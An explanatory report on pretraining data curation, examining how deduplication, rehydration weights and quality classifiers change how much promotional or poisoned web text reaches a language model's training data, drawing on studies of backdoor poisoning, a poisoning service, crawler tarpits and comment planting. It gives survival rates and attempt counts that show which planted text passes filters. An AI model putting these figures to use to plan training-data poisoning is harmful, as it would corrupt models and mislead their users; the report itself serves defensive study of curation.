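TxT360, an open corpus that Tang and colleagues released in 2024, works this way. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained mainly on this corpus. The web part comes from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. When a cluster contains pages from several places, the pipeline keeps a page from a curated source over one from Common Crawl, and a recent page over an old one. A page with two to five copies then appears three times in training, one with five to 100 copies five times, one with 101 to 1,000 copies eight times, and one with more than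 1,000 copies ten times. (The published ranges overlap at five.) The developers chose these numbers by judgement, guided by some small-scale experiments.

| Copies found | Times shown | Compared with training once on every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 times as much |
| 10 | 5 | 2-fold cut |
| 100 | 5 | 20-fold cut |
| 1,000 | 8 | 125-fold cut |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000-fold cut |

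A text with 10,000 copies thus becomes one document that appears ten times in training. That is a 1,000-fold cut, compared with 10,000-fold from deduplication alone. Rehydration can also increase the dose. A page with two copies appears three times, once more than it would without deduplication.

Even after this repetition, web pages with more than 1,000 copies, including versions with added questions and answers, make up only about 0.009% of the K2-V2 mix, according to its published breakdown. If that share is measured in tokens, it is about a billion of the 12 trillion, which is more than 2,000 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. Most of these pages have nothing to do with any one campaign. *K2-V2* reports that clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain standard commercial text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, while small clusters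 are typically pages that someone keeps updating, such as staff lists. But heavily copied pages can still make up much of the training text about one obscure product.

The K2-V2 developers added some web pages to the training mix a second time, with questions and answers at the end. They used a filter for quality and formatting to select about 22% of the web documents, and a smaller language model wrote questions and answers about most of these. In a sample of 8,000 documents, a model acting as judge found that the source page supported over 95% of the question-answer pairs on average, but this check didn't test whether the page was true. If a promotional page passed the filter and claimed that a scale is accurate to a tenth of a gram, a faithful pair would repeat the claim as the answer to a question customers ask. Adding the page again with these pairs raises both the number of exposures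 and the number of tokens in the dose calculation.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, object to the TxT360 weights because cluster sizes depend on the size of the corpus, so weights tuned on English will not suit a language with much less text. They also found that the most heavily copied documents are generally of lower quality, which means the rule tends to repeat lower-quality documents most often.

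Penedo and colleagues' alternative uses the rule-based filters that come after deduplication. For each cluster size, they calculate the share of documents that the filters remove. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of ten, sizes with a removal rate above the overall average get a weight of one, and sizes in between get intermediate weights. In French, the removal rate was high for pages with no copies, lower for moderately copied pages, and high again for the most copied. Most of the other languages they checked had the same U shape, often shifted according to corpus size. Results from training on documents from different ranges of cluster sizes agreed closely with the removal rates.

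Penedo and colleagues tested each step of their pipeline by training separate models for nine languages on 350 billion tokens. Rehydration generally raised the average benchmark score, including in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all. They had to keep the runs fairly short and, as in FineWeb, they measured ability, so we can infer little from the gain about how rehydration affects a planted claim.

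The weights from *FineWeb2* should reduce the dose from the largest clusters, but they depend only on cluster size. A promotional template with 30 copies gets the same weight as a widely reprinted reference page with 30 copies. If pages with 30 copies pass the quality filters at a high rate on average, both may appear ten times. To prevent this, the filters would have to remove the template itself, but their rules check features such as repeated words and punctuation, which don't show why a page was written.

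Nijkamp and colleagues agree that copies contain information about quality, but they object to building it into the corpus without disclosing it. In their view, a pipeline that leaves some duplicates in place gives common documents extra weight, and anyone who later tests the data cannot separate that effect from others. They suspect that benchmark scores encourage the practice, since leaving in frequent documents can make a new dataset look better than it is.

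For the xGen-small models, Nijkamp and colleagues recorded the number of copies of each document as metadata and used it as one signal of quality alongside several classifiers. They also recorded how many snapshots and how many web domains contained each document. They increased the weight of documents separately for each signal and then merged the results, so that no single signal could dominate. This should limit how much a poisoning campaign gains from repetition alone, though its pages could still benefit from the copy count if they also score well with the classifiers. Nijkamp and colleagues say their experiments confirm that documents with many copies are often better, but they note that the literature contains little formal evidence for this.

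The xGen-small pipeline keeps several variants from each cluster so that training can repeat a good document in different wording. This makes it more likely that a magazine's review and an altered copy of it both survive when they fall into the same cluster, but it also gives the model several versions of the same message when the whole cluster is promotional.

### Reworded copies

Rehydration repeats only copies that the pipeline has identified. If someone rewrites an advertisement 1,000 times and MinHash matches none of the versions, each version forms its own cluster with a weight of one, so the model trains on all 1,000. The TxT360 rule would have reduced 1,000 exact copies to eight.

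These versions might still do less than exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy adds to a model's memory of the original wording. They generated sequences of 100 tokens and tossed a coin for each one to decide whether to include it and several altered versions in the training data or leave them all out. They then continued the pretraining of four small models and tested how well each model's probabilities for the original sequences revealed which ones it had trained on. This is easier when a model has memorised more sequences.

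Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with exact copies to find how many had the same effect as a set of altered copies. They divided that number by the number of altered copies to get the exact duplicate equivalent, *ρ*. An altered copy with *ρ* = 1 adds as much as an exact copy, and one with *ρ* = 0 adds nothing.

| Change to the original 100 tokens | Exact duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|
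| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover different models, and the other rows are for one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

People often cite this work for the claim that a near-duplicate has about 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy. The paper's abstract gives 0.8 as an upper figure ("as much as"), and its discussion gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 when about 10% of the tokens are edited. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from the material a model reads when in use, treats 0.8 as an approximate value for fuzzy duplicates in general. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*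 (Ntumba, 2026), an announcement from the researchers' university, Imperial College London, says that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is true of light edits, but the measured effect of full paraphrases was between about an eighth and a third of an exact copy's.

Shilov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to shared wording. On average, the GPT-4o paraphrases shared 73 tokens with the original, the Mistral ones 56 and the Llama ones 37, and the effect fell in the same order. Preserving the meaning helped only a little. With ten tokens replaced, choosing substitutes that fitted the context raised *ρ* from 0.54 to 0.65. The models were small and already pretrained, and the researchers caution that larger models trained from scratch may depend more on meaning.

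The researchers also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and scanned 5% of the corpus for variants. From this they estimated that the full corpus contained, besides the exact copies, about 4,000 variants of each sequence within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Document deduplication leaves such passages in place when the surrounding documents differ. Removing exact repeats of 50-token passages would have caught many of the closest variants, but about 2,500 per sequence would remain within 20 edits. These figures do not describe typical text, because the researchers chose sequences that already had many exact copies. Some variants came from Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow almost the same template, so such copies do not always come from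 spammers.

These experiments measure verbatim memorisation, meaning how well a model retains particular strings of words, and not whether it believes a claim or recommends a product. A paraphrase adds little to the memory of one exact sentence, but it may add as much as any other document to the association between a brand and the word "accurate". It may even add more than an exact copy if varied wording helps a model apply the association to new questions. A model can also memorise an advertisement word for word and still recommend something else. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the number of paraphrases multiplied by 0.34, or by 0.8, as the dose of an untriggered poison. It is safer to count the tokens in every surviving version.

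### What does a large number of copies mean?

Nearly the same text may appear on 500 sites because 500 editors thought a news agency's report was worth printing, or because one company filled in a template 500 times. The count is the same in both cases, but the first would be a reason to repeat the document in training and the second a reason to show it once or not at all.

There is evidence that copies often indicate quality. FineWeb's comparison of kept and removed pages supports this for small clusters, as do the removal rates in *FineWeb2*. *K2-V2* recommends using the number of years a document persists as a simple sign of quality. In its training mix, pages with at least two copies make up 79% of the text from the quality-filtered subset and 53% of the text from other web pages, although the same repetition rule inflates both figures.

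The evidence suggests that the largest clusters tend to contain low-quality text. Besides the disclaimers in TxT360, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes placeholder text written for search engines and repeated across websites. But a campaign can also produce smaller clusters. The cluster sizes that look best on average vary with the corpus, and they may also include press releases, advertisements and product descriptions that retailers copy from the manufacturer.

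The kitchen scale example illustrates how much the policy matters. Suppose again that every page about the scale appears in 12 snapshots, so each of the company's templates has 6,000 copies and each independent page has 12. Assume that deduplication finds every copy, that ten of the 20 templates pass the filters, and that the encyclopedia article appears three times under every policy.

| Policy | Times shown, per template | Times shown, per independent page | Company's share |
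|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 6,000 | 12 | 99% |
| One copy in the whole corpus | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| One copy per snapshot | 12 | 12 | 20% |
| One copy in each of 16 random shards | 16 | about 9 | 31% |
| TxT360 weights | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| FineWeb2 method, if the filters remove few 12-copy pages and many 6,000-copy pages | 1 | 10 | 2% |

All five forms of deduplication remove most of the company's advantage, and they differ little by comparison. The last row is close to the best case for *FineWeb2*. If pages with 6,000 copies passed the filters as often as pages with 12, both would appear equally often and the company's share would return to about 20%.

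The outcome also depends on how long the competing text has existed. For a new product that has appeared in only one snapshot, each template has 500 copies and each independent page has one. With the TxT360 weights, the training data would include each template eight times and each independent page once, giving the company 65% of the text. Keeping one copy, whether in the whole corpus or per snapshot, would leave the company with 19%.

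A developer therefore has to weigh different gains and risks under each policy:

- *One copy in the whole corpus* gives the strictest limit on repetition and saves computation. The price is that a page which people have maintained and reprinted for ten years counts no more than one that appeared once and vanished. FineWeb's results suggest that this can also make the model worse.
- *One copy per snapshot* gave FineWeb better scores and is simple to run. It gives more weight to text that stays online, whoever wrote it, and a developer who trains on the full corpus may repeat some pages dozens of times without having chosen to.
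- *One copy per shard* cuts memory use and limits the largest clusters. The limit depends on the number of shards, so a decision about computing resources also changes the dose.
- *Weights that rise with the number of copies* make repetition explicit and let good documents benefit from being common. They also give mass-produced text its greatest advantage over text that exists in only one copy, which includes most honest reviews of a new product.
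- *Weights based on removal rates* avoid rewarding the most heavily copied text. They work well against promotion only if promotional clusters have sizes at which the filters also remove a lot of other text.
- *Copy counts stored as metadata* allow the developer to combine them with other signals and to change the weights later without repeating the deduplication. This takes more work, and the benefit depends on whether the other signals can recognise a promotional page.

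## Do quality filters demote promotional and spam-like pages?

The term *p* in the dose formula is the chance that a page left after deduplication passes the quality filters. The kitchen scale example set *p* at 0.5 for the company's pages, but the real figure depends on the style of the page. Filters remove most keyword lists, link pages and catalogue entries. They are much less likely to remove promotion written in fluent, informative prose, because they don't check whether a page is true or who paid for it.

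### Rules

Many pipelines borrow their rule-based filters from C4 and from Gopher, an early DeepMind language model. The C4 rules mostly check individual lines for features such as punctuation, but they also remove pages containing words from a blocklist. The Gopher rules apply to the whole document. They limit length, symbols and repetition, and require a few very common English words such as "the" and "with".

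In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and counted the remaining tokens. The first three rows show each filter on its own.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English language detector | 28.2% |
| Repetition rules | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule | 50.4% |
| All the RefinedWeb rules, including those above | 13% |
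| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% |

A page that repeats "best kitchen scale" on every line would fail the repetition rules, but a well-edited advertisement has the same surface features as any other well-edited page, so the rules can't single it out. The rules also remove useful text, some of which may be evidence that competes with the promotional claims. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that standard rules discard 18% of high-quality tokens.

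### Quality classifiers

The single score that a quality classifier gives each page depends on the examples its builders chose as good.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the training data for the DCLM classifier. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, where the builders paired each question with its top-voted answer. The contrasting examples were random pages from a web corpus similar to RefinedWeb. The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast program. The version that scored best in the main tests in *DataComp-LM* uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, and the developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents. Such a classifier can recognise the vocabulary of a helpful explanation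 but can't check its claims.

FineWeb-Edu is a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Its builders used Llama 3 70B to rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5, then trained a model with about 110 million parameters to predict the ratings. They kept pages with a predicted score of at least 3.

The Dolma 3 pipeline sets thresholds separately for each topic, so a page about kitchen equipment is compared with other pages on that topic, not with physics lectures. This should keep more pages about kitchen scales, whether from the company or from independent reviewers. Some developers also repeat the highest-scoring pages. When they do, a good score raises both *p* and *r* in the dose formula.

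### What a high score means

Developers often describe a classifier as finding web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, show that this is only half right. If a classifier has learned its task perfectly from equal numbers of good examples and ordinary pages, its score for a page *x* is

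score(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

Here *g* is how likely the page would be among the good examples and *w* is how likely it would be on the ordinary web. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two. A page can score well because it resembles the good examples or because it is unlike most of the web. The frequencies in this table are hypothetical:

| Page | Per million good examples | Per million web pages | Score |
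|---|---|---|---|
| List of keywords and prices | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Independent buying guide | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Company's buying guide in the same style | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Odd text that is rare everywhere | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

The keyword list scores badly because pages like it are common on the web but rare among the good examples. The two guides get the same score because the classifier has no information about who wrote them.

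Nait Saada and colleagues tested this account by training models with 350 million parameters on text selected with increasingly strict thresholds. Accuracy on a science benchmark generally rose as the threshold tightened. If stricter selection brought the text closer to the good examples, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting those examples. But with most sets of good examples, they improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, strict selection made them worse at predicting the examples than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that the filter works largely by removing bad pages, and that its score reflects style and subject more than general quality.

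The experiments are small and don't involve promotion, but they suggest fairly clearly that a classifier demotes promotional text to the extent that the text's style is more common on the web than among the good examples it was trained on. Most advertising has such a style, but an advertisement that reads like a patient answer to a beginner's question may not.

### Product pages, press releases and reviews

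Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, give the best figures on how classifiers affect different kinds of page. They used language models to label each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as product page, press release or user review. Their corpus of 200 billion tokens had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. Product pages still made up 11.5% of it, more than any other format except personal blogs, while spam and advertisements made up 2.2%.

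The researchers set aside about a billion tokens for testing and selected the 30 billion with the highest scores from each classifier, or about 15% of the remainder. They report the share of each format before and after. If those shares count tokens, we can estimate how much of each format survived:

| Format | Share before selection | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5% | 4% |
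| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Press releases and other organisational news | 3.4% | 12% | 3% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 12% | 3% |
| Listicles, such as "top 10" articles | 3.1% | 14% | 15% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 11% | 17% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 8% | 23% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 2% | 10% |
| Knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries | 3.6% | 64% | 29% |
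| All text | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Both classifiers demote openly promotional product pages, which survive at about a third of the average rate with FineWeb-Edu and a quarter with DCLM. DCLM also removes nearly all press releases, but FineWeb-Edu keeps them almost as often as other text. Listicles such as "the ten best kitchen scales" survive at about the average rate with both classifiers, although they are an obvious format for promotion. DCLM keeps comment sections at an above-average rate, which could help text planted in them pass the filter.

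The filters also remove competing evidence. FineWeb-Edu keeps a smaller share of user reviews than of product pages. Suppose a company's product pages and its customers' reviews supply equal amounts of text before filtering. At the average retention rates, the company's share rises from 50% to about 77% with FineWeb-Edu and falls to about 28% with DCLM. A filter can therefore cut the dose from product pages by 95% and still increase the company's share of the text about its product. An encyclopedia article would limit this effect, since knowledge articles survive filtering far more often than any other format in the table, but an obscure product won't have one.

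A page's topic also affects whether it passes the filter. Both classifiers cut the share of text about home and hobbies, a category that includes appliances, by half or more, while FineWeb-Edu more than doubles the share about health. Promotion for a food supplement would therefore tend to pass more often than promotion for a kitchen scale, but independent writing about supplements would also pass more often.

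These averages poorly predict whether a filter will keep an individual page, especially with DCLM. Wettig and colleagues replaced each classifier's selection with a random one that had the same mix of topics and formats. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's, so DCLM's benefit depends more on choosing between pages of the same kind. A well-written product page may have a much higher than 4% chance of being kept.

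The format labels also come from a small model given only a page's text and address. Wettig and colleagues warn that an organisation's "about" page can look like a knowledge article but contain unverified self-promotion. If the model labelled a disguised advertisement as a knowledge article, the advertisement would count towards the 64% and not the 5%, so the table's figure for promotion describes only pages that are recognisably promotional.

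### Text from a poisoning service

The most direct test with real poison is *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. It examines Poison Fountain, a service that some opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and code to web crawlers. (This team is different from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who ran the pretraining experiments described earlier.) The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, including 968 of text and 1,003 of code. Three annotators checked a sample and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 69.6% of the text documents. Most of the text reads like technical documentation and doesn't promote anything, but because it is fluent and often false, it is a useful test of whether filters respond to content.

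Zhang and colleagues ran the text through reproductions of three pipelines, together with 1,904 pages straight from Common Crawl and several other sets for comparison:

| Text | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl, pages that passed the language check | 33.2% | 46.8% | – |
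| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The poison survived C4 at about the same rate as pages that passed the language check, and FineWeb at less than half their rate. It appears to survive both pipelines more often than ordinary pages when compared with the whole raw crawl, mainly because only 28.1% of the crawl was in English and the pipelines remove other languages.

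A single Gopher rule, which requires most words to contain a letter and does not check for errors, accounted for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain text. The rule also removes genuine technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the poison written as documentation, but only 0.3% of real documentation of similar length. The annotators had checked 158 text documents and found errors in 69.6% of them. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the error rate, but there is no sign that it lowered it.

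In the DCLM results, a survival rate of 0.1% means a single document and 0.2% of the raw crawl means about four, so the difference between them is too small to interpret. The reproduced pipeline also removed nearly 99% of pages already in FineWeb. Much of the removal came from steps other than the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues ran DCLM's classifier directly on the poisoned text, it placed 42.6% of it above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The 42.6% is probably the more relevant figure for promotional prose in ordinary sentences, which would not break the rule that caught the documentation.

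FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the poisoned text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave to pages from FineWeb. The classifier evidently did not penalise the errors, but both averages are far below the threshold of 3, so they give little indication of how much of either text would pass the filter.

The researchers also tested crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. One of them, Nepenthes, chains together words that often follow one another, so its text has plausible phrases but no overall meaning. Between 2.0% and 6.7% of its pages survived, depending on the pipeline and the text behind the generator. Another, Iocaine, produces titles, metadata and links without an article. None of its output survived DCLM or FineWeb, but DCLM's classifier, run alone, placed 89.7% of it above the threshold. This is probably because these word strings resemble neither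 the good examples nor ordinary pages, like the odd text in the table of hypothetical scores. In the full pipeline, earlier steps removed all of it before it reached the classifier, which is a good reason to keep rules even when a pipeline has a classifier. Across the generated pages, survival depended more on page layout than on whether the text was true.

Some of this material has reached real corpora. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three poisoning or tarpit sites in the first half of 2026. Two of its 2025 crawls captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and Zhang and colleagues also searched the part of the released FineWeb corpus built from those crawls and found one Nepenthes page. Their reproduction of FineWeb kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one of the 36 would remain, so the reproduction seems reasonably accurate.

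Poisoned code survived even more often than poisoned text. In a reproduction of the pipeline for StarCoder2, a programming model, 93.6% of the poisoned code survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The annotators found errors in two-thirds of the poisoned code documents they checked.

Finally, the researchers compared each document in three published sets of poisoned data with its clean original. The sets contained movie reviews with a trigger word, code designed to corrupt a programming assistant, and harmful answers tied to a trigger. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. All three sets are backdoor attacks, and some poisoned documents differ from their clean versions by only a few words, so similar survival rates are unsurprising. The results are weak evidence about promotion, which can change a whole page,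 but they show that a document can become harmful without becoming noticeably more likely to fail a filter.

### Which promotional pages are demoted?

Quality filters remove most keyword-stuffed pages, link farms and bare product listings. Many fail the rule-based filters, and the classifiers then remove around 90% or more of the rest. A campaign that relies on such pages will have an effective dose much smaller than the number of pages it publishes.

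By contrast, promotion written as a buying guide, a comparison or an answer to a common question is similar in style to the good examples, and nothing in these studies suggests that a filter demotes it for its commercial purpose. None of the studies compared promotional and independent articles matched for style, so we don't know exactly how often each survives filtering. But the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers don't separately measure commercial purpose or accuracy, so a large difference would be surprising.

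Some newer tools measure commercial purpose. Idahl and colleagues point out that a page can score well for educational value while containing heavy commercial bias. Their propella-1 models label each document on 18 properties, including a five-level rating of how much commercial influence affects its objectivity. A developer could use these labels to keep pages with high educational value and low commercial bias, which a single score doesn't allow. The researchers have released labels for over three billion documents from existing corpora, in English and 14 other European languages.

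Labelling takes considerable computation, but a large developer could manage it. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor to label a million documents, or roughly 10,000 hours for a billion. In one run, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours using 3,936 older processors.

Such a rating should help against advertising that reads as advertising. It could also correct the problem with user reviews if developers relaxed the educational threshold for pages with low commercial bias. It may do less against hidden advertisements, which have no obvious sales language, or against a campaign about a politician, which isn't commercial. The evaluation also measures agreement with another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than with people who know who paid for each page.

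Checking whether pages are true would be more direct but harder. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors their annotators had found in Poison Fountain's output. The best model's agreement with the annotators was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale. The models most often missed errors that require reading the whole document.

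### The case for weaker filtering

Filtering discards most of the web, and developers of very large models may soon want to use some of the discarded text. Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes for many passes on the sample and on each version. They then measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner corpora. The filtered versions gave better results when computing power was limited. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five.

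When the researchers also added junk to the training data, random strings did little harm to the larger models, and extra documents with shuffled words often helped, perhaps because related words still appeared together. They then repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They extrapolate that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens could start to give better results than training on its filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on the whole pool about 70 times.

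At more ordinary scales, filtering still helps. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did significantly better on eight benchmarks with filtered text than with randomly selected text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of text to keep grows gradually with computing power. For one corpus, it rose from 3% towards 10%, and for another, it was predicted to be 30% at 10²³ operations. The fitted trends imply that a hundredfold increase in computing power roughly doubles the best share for the first corpus and roughly triples it for the second. Looser filters are therefore more plausible in the near term than no filters.

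None of this work measures resistance to poisoning. Unlike random strings, a campaign repeats a consistent message, and a model can become better at predicting general text while acquiring a preference for one brand. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text resembling high-quality text could do harm, but say they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. A campaign about one product would be a tiny part of Common Crawl, so their finding does little to rule one out.

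Looser filters would raise the absolute dose, but their effect on the company's share depends on what the filters had been removing. Suppose the developer of the kitchen scale example keeps deduplication and drops the quality filters, so that all 20 of the company's templates enter the corpus:

| What the filters had been removing | Company's share with filters | Company's share without |
|---|---|---|
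| Half the templates and half the independent pages | 19% | 19% |
| 19 of the 20 templates and half the independent pages | 2% | 19% |
| Half the templates and four-fifths of the independent pages | 19% | 9% |

The second row resembles a campaign of crude product pages, where weaker filtering removes a real protection. The third resembles a campaign of polished guides competing with short customer reviews, where weaker filtering would help the reviews more than the guides. If a name has no competing text, the company's share is 100% however strong the filter is, and the larger dose from weaker filtering increases the risk.

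Dropping deduplication as well would be far more dangerous, because the company's pages would again make up almost all the text about its scale. The unfiltered pool in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues still contains duplicates, but their smallest sample was about one part in 360,000 of it. A text with 10,000 copies in the pool would usually not appear in that sample, so the experiments can't show what mass duplication does to a model.

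## How much planted text gets through a whole pipeline, and does it change the model?

The survival rates above describe single stages, or whole pages that a poisoner controls. Someone can also add text to other people's pages, for example in the comments under a recipe or a news story. Graf and colleagues studied such additions in July 2026 and produced the fullest estimate so far of how much planted text gets from the open web into a training corpus. Their analysis, HalfLife, divides this path into stages, estimates the share of text that gets through each one, and multiplies the shares.

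They sampled pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and used the published Dolma 3 filters:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Share of all sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section open to outsiders | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The 5.5% is the product of the pass rates of three filtering steps, which are 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%. The paper's introduction gives the overall rate as 0.15%, slightly more than these stages imply.

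At a success rate of 0.13%, it would take about 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts, which at the same rate would put about 130 to 1,300 comments into the corpus.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no open comment section. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. Extraction and filtering cut the dose about 25-fold, and the rest of the 750-fold reduction comes from counting pages where nobody could have planted anything. The 4% is a better measure of how well curation works than the 0.13%, which is useful only for someone who picks pages at random.

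The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the page it is on. In one test, Graf and colleagues added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia to a page about education. The quality classifier gave the page a score of 0.003, about 300 times the threshold for that topic. They also repeatedly revised planted comments based on results from public filters, but this did not make the comments significantly more likely to survive.

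A filter that is unaffected by the planted comment removes it only when it rejects the host page for some other reason. In *Olmo 3*, for example, the rules and the English filter kept 15.1% of 252.6 billion crawled documents. Length limits removed 40% of the pool and symbol limits another 22%.

### How far the estimate carries over to other pipelines

No replication of HalfLife seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The nearest independent check is the work on Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, who measured how many raw Common Crawl pages survive three other pipelines. Putting their rates in place of the 5.5%, and leaving the other stages unchanged, gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the pipeline:

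| Pipeline | Pages that pass | Comments included per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | 3,700 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 2,100 |
| Dolma 3 | 5.5% | 1,300 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 50 |

The DCLM figure is based on about four surviving pages, and pages with comment sections may pass at different rates from others. The reproduction of C4 extracts the text of the full page, while FineWeb uses software that tries to isolate the main content, so the 71.9% would not hold for both. On these rough figures, C4 would let in nearly three times as many comments as Dolma 3, and DCLM less than a twentieth as many. Commercial developers don't publish their filters in enough detail to place them in this table.

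HalfLife also starts from pages already in Common Crawl's archive, but some planted text never reaches it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked eight public addresses that people had described as serving poison or tarpit pages, and found such text in the archive for only three. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only rate-limit messages, and one assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without it. Another served ordinary blog posts, and the last had no record in the archive.

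To avoid harming real websites or their users, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on local copies of common website software to test whether the comments reached the extracted text. They estimated the number of open comment sections from the code of saved pages. That code does not reveal protections that run on a site's own server, so they may have overestimated how many pages accept planted text. Human moderators could also delete a comment before the crawler returns. If moderation and spam filters together stopped nine comments in ten, the overall rate would fall to 0.013%, and getting 250 comments included would take about 1.9 million attempts.

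This suggests that website owners can do more about planted comments than quality filters can. In the sampled part of the snapshot, 372,883 pages had comment sections, and 84,429 of them (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. WordPress ran 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a large effect.

Developers could also have the extraction software drop all comments. For the kitchen scale, that would remove the planted praise, but also genuine complaints from owners that counter it. Graf and colleagues instead suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. They also propose comparing snapshots to find newly added comments.

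### Why deduplication makes no difference

Document-level deduplication did not affect how many planted comments survived, because each comment sits on a different page. Suppose the same 37-word comment appears under two unrelated articles of 1,000 words each. The pages share the comment's 33 five-word sequences, out of about 2,030 different ones across both pages. The pages' Jaccard similarity is therefore 33 / 2,030, or less than 2%, while Dolma 3's version of MinHash is designed to detect pairs with a similarity of about 80%.

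When the planted text fills the page, deduplication can work much better. One tarpit that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses, so the archive's 179 captures from it contained only 55 distinct documents. Removing identical documents would have eliminated only 16 of the 525 captures from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which generate new text for each request or address.

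Deduplication can favour the version of a page that contains the planted comment. Dolma 3 keeps the most recent copy from each group of near-duplicates. If the crawler saved an article before and after someone added a comment, the pipeline would keep only the copy with the comment. A pipeline that deduplicates each snapshot separately would keep both copies, plus another copy of the comment from every later snapshot in which it appears. The HalfLife rate applies to one saved page, so it does not include this repetition.

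Passage removal, which deletes repeated text from inside documents, seems better suited to the problem, but whether it works depends on the minimum length of text it removes. Dolma 3 removes repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, but a typical comment has only 37.5 words. The same comment could appear word for word on thousands of pages without being removed, unless some of the surrounding text was also repeated.

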